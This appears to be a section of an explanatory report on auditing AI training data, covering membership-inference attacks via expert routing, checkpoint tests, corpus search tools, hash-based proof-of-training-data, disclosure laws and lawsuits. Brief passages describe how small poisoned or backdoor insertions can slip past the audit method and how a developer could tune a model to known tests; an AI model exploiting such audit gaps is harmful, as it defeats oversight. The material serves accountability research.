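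The clearest gain on matched data comes from *mixture-of-experts* models. These split some layers into many sub-networks, or experts, and use a router to send each token to a few of them. A company may log the router's choices to monitor its systems. In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three such models on research papers, code and Wikipedia articles, using sets on which blind classifiers stayed near chance. Adding the routing data to an already strong attack raised the share of members caught at a 1% false-positive rate in all nine combinations of model and text, by 2.7 to 9.4 percentage points. For one model on research papers, the share rose from 86.9% to 95.3%.

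However, the test conditions strongly favoured the attack. It targeted fine-tuning data, used the public base model for comparison, and was trained using other copies that the researchers had fine-tuned on similar texts. The signal from how the router processed the text had an AUC of only 0.522 after one pass over the fine-tuning data and 0.661 after two. Routing data would probably reveal much less about a far larger pre-training set.

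None of these attacks bounds the false-positive rate for a disputed text, because each sets its threshold using labelled non-members, which may differ from that text. But access to the weights makes tests based on a random draw much easier to run, because the auditor can compute the loss on a canary and on as many of the alternatives that could have been drawn instead as the available compute allows.

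### Intermediate checkpoints

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Banaei and colleagues found with OLMo 2 that comparing two checkpoints gives weak evidence about a single text.

Checkpoints are more useful alongside a record of what the model processed between them. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, measured how much better a model predicts a training text d than texts held out of training:

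M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d under weights W

The training data was divided into blocks, and a checkpoint was saved after each. For GPT-2 and Pythia models, the average of M over a block was highest at the checkpoint saved just after that block, and then gradually fell. An auditor can therefore check whether a developer's stated order of training is plausible, even by sampling only 1% of each block. But the developer must hand over at least some of the data.

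### Searching the training data

An auditor who can search the corpus can check directly whether it contains an exact copy of a text, instead of inferring it. Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a *suffix array*, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

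Take the five-word corpus "the cat saw the dog". Sorting the positions by what follows gives:

| Position | Text from that position onwards |
|---|---|
| 2 | cat saw the dog |
| 5 | dog |
| 3 | saw the dog |
| 1 | the cat saw the dog |
| 4 | the dog |

The suffix array is the first column (2, 5, 3, 1, 4). All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. To count "the", the program finds the first and last entries that start with it, which gives a count of two. It finds each end by repeatedly halving the list, so even 1.4 trillion entries take only about 41 steps. Phrase length makes little difference, whereas a table of all phrases would become unmanageable for phrases longer than a few words.

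The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for the position. The index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took up about 10 terabytes, and one large computer built it in about two days. Counting a phrase's occurrences took less than 20 milliseconds on average, with the index on disk and no graphics processors. The team put a public search page online for several open corpora, including the Pile and Dolma, which was made for the first OLMo models.

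Because OLMo's training data is public, anyone can check whether a particular sentence is in it, how often it occurs and in which documents. Tao Shi and colleagues used infini-gram to index OLMo 2's full training data when they chose non-members for OLMO-DETECT. Spiesberger and colleagues found several tasks from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's data, which is more direct evidence than any attack on the model's outputs could have provided.

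Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that works in the other direction, starting from the model's output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how it works:

1. Split the output into tokens.
2. From the start of each word, find the longest run of tokens that occurs somewhere in the training data.
3. Adjust the ends of each run so that it doesn't break a word in two.
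4. Discard any run that lies inside a longer one.

In a short biography of Celine Dion written by a model, the words "Born on March 30, 1968, in" matched a document in the training data. The match doesn't show that the model learned them from that document. It might have learned the date from another page and put it in a common phrase.

These tools match wording rather than meaning. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on 7-token snippets, which seldom contained a renamed item. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke up the matches and the true source no longer ranked first.

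Inexact searches catch more than exact ones. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) lists 36 benchmark questions that only its inexact search flagged, several of which were manually classed as having the same content in other words. Spiesberger and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, looked for close matches, and had a language model judge a sample of them. They searched only 1% of the pre-training data. If a question had a single paraphrase in the full data, a random 1% sample would miss it 99% of the time.

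A search could also mislead the auditor if the company left some training documents out of its index. The search would find nothing for those documents, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model had not trained on them. An accused company might have reason to hide data this way, although OLMo's developers have little.

### Proving what went into training

An auditor can check a developer's account of its data by repeating the training and comparing the resulting weights, but for a large model this costs too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a cheaper method, which they call *proof-of-training-data*. It relies on a *hash*, a short code computed from a file that changes completely if anyone alters even one bit of the file:

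1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of every item in the dataset, joins the hashes together with a short random number, and hashes the result:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is the hash function, the d's are the data items, r is the random number, and ∘ means joining end to end.

2. A public random-number generator, started from s, determines the model's initial weights and the order of the data.
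3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves checkpoints.
4. Later, the developer gives the auditor the data, the training code and the checkpoints.
5. The auditor recomputes s and checks that the initial weights and the order of the data follow from it.
6. The auditor samples texts from each block and checks that M jumps at the checkpoint just after the block.
7. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights, retrains a few blocks, and checks that the results are close to the saved checkpoints.

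The hash ties the dataset to one particular run. If the developer later swaps a single document, s changes, the whole order of the data changes with it, and the checkpoints no longer match. According to Choi and colleagues, this rules out forged training logs like those that Kong and colleagues produced for image classifiers. It also addresses a problem raised in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), that a developer could train on private data first and on the approved data afterwards. A model that starts from weights fixed by s cannot have had earlier training.

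Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests require about 1.3% of the original training computation when the auditor samples 1% of the data, not counting the retraining. They tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. When they joined two separate runs to hide some of the data, the weights changed abruptly at the join and the model showed no memorization of the blocks before it. When they secretly added 5% more data to one block, from a different source, the sampling test did not detect it because the auditor had no copy of the extra texts. However, the addition caused an unusually large change in the weights, and retraining the block confirmed it.

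Smaller additions can go undetected. Suppose a developer divides training into 1,000 blocks and hides some documents in one of them. An auditor who retrains ten blocks at random has a 1% chance of picking the right one. The 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would make up about 0.16% of such a block, far less than the 5% in this experiment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors.

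The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the developer can't hash the data in advance. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023. The auditor needs hardware similar to the developer's, and the researchers do not claim that their tests would stop every forgery.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an earlier proposal, describes how a developer could avoid showing the auditor its data, weights and code. The auditor holds only hashes of the data and checkpoints. The developer loads the files onto a computing cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage. The cluster confirms that the files match the hashes and runs the checks, so the auditor learns the result without seeing the files. Both sides would have to agree on who builds and inspects the cluster.

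### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's template, from July 2025, developers list the large public datasets they used, the periods in which their crawlers collected data, and the top 10% of web domains by volume of content scraped. They also state whether they used licensed data, data from their users, or text written by other models. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Such a summary could show that a developer scraped GitHub, but not whether it trained on the fix for a particular SWE-bench task.

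The Commission can demand more information than the public gets. Article 91 of the Act lets it request a developer's technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the developer selected and filtered it. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Act doesn't expressly mention a search of the whole corpus. The Act's timetable allowed the Commission to enforce these duties with fines from 2 August 2026.

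California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets, including the sources or owners, when the data was collected, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range. An auditor would learn roughly what kinds of data a company used, but not whether a particular document was included.

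Lawsuits can produce much more detail. In the authors' case against OpenAI, the two sides agreed in 2024 that the authors' lawyers could inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access. The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's data on machines the company provided. That November, they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of the results. Most of the files were recoverable, but the lost folder names made them useless for tracing where the company had used the articles.

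Evidence in *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. No test of the model could have revealed that number, since a company may download a book without training on it. But inspection in a lawsuit is slow and expensive, covers only what is relevant to the claims, and usually comes with confidentiality orders. A benchmark developer or safety researcher with no legal claim can't use it.

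### Why developers withhold data

Developers treat their choice and mixture of data as a trade secret because it may give them an advantage over competitors. xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing in part that the law would force it to give up such secrets. Privacy is another reason not to disclose the data, because web pages and users' conversations contain personal details that a public search tool would make easier to find. Disclosure also creates legal risk because it gives potential claimants more information to use in lawsuits, which can be expensive. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the *Bartz* case.

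*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that secure access can address concerns about leaks. Auditors could run their tests through a restricted interface that never releases the weights, or work on site under confidentiality agreements. Financial auditors handle secrets under similar rules, and the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. These safeguards address leaks to competitors, but they don't remove a developer's fear of what the auditor might find. Casper and colleagues expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires otherwise.

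They mainly argue that an auditor who can only query a model can show that a problem exists but can't rule one out, because there are too many possible inputs to test. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Even with full access to the weights, an auditor can't evaluate the data. They say this requires the data itself, along with documentation of how the developer built the model.

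*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a partly opposing case. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that queries show how the actual system behaves and carry fewer risks than stronger access. That argument suits capability tests but is much weaker for questions about training data, because two models can behave almost identically even if only one of them trained on the disputed text. For those questions, the developer's records are better evidence than any number of queries, if someone can check that the records are complete.
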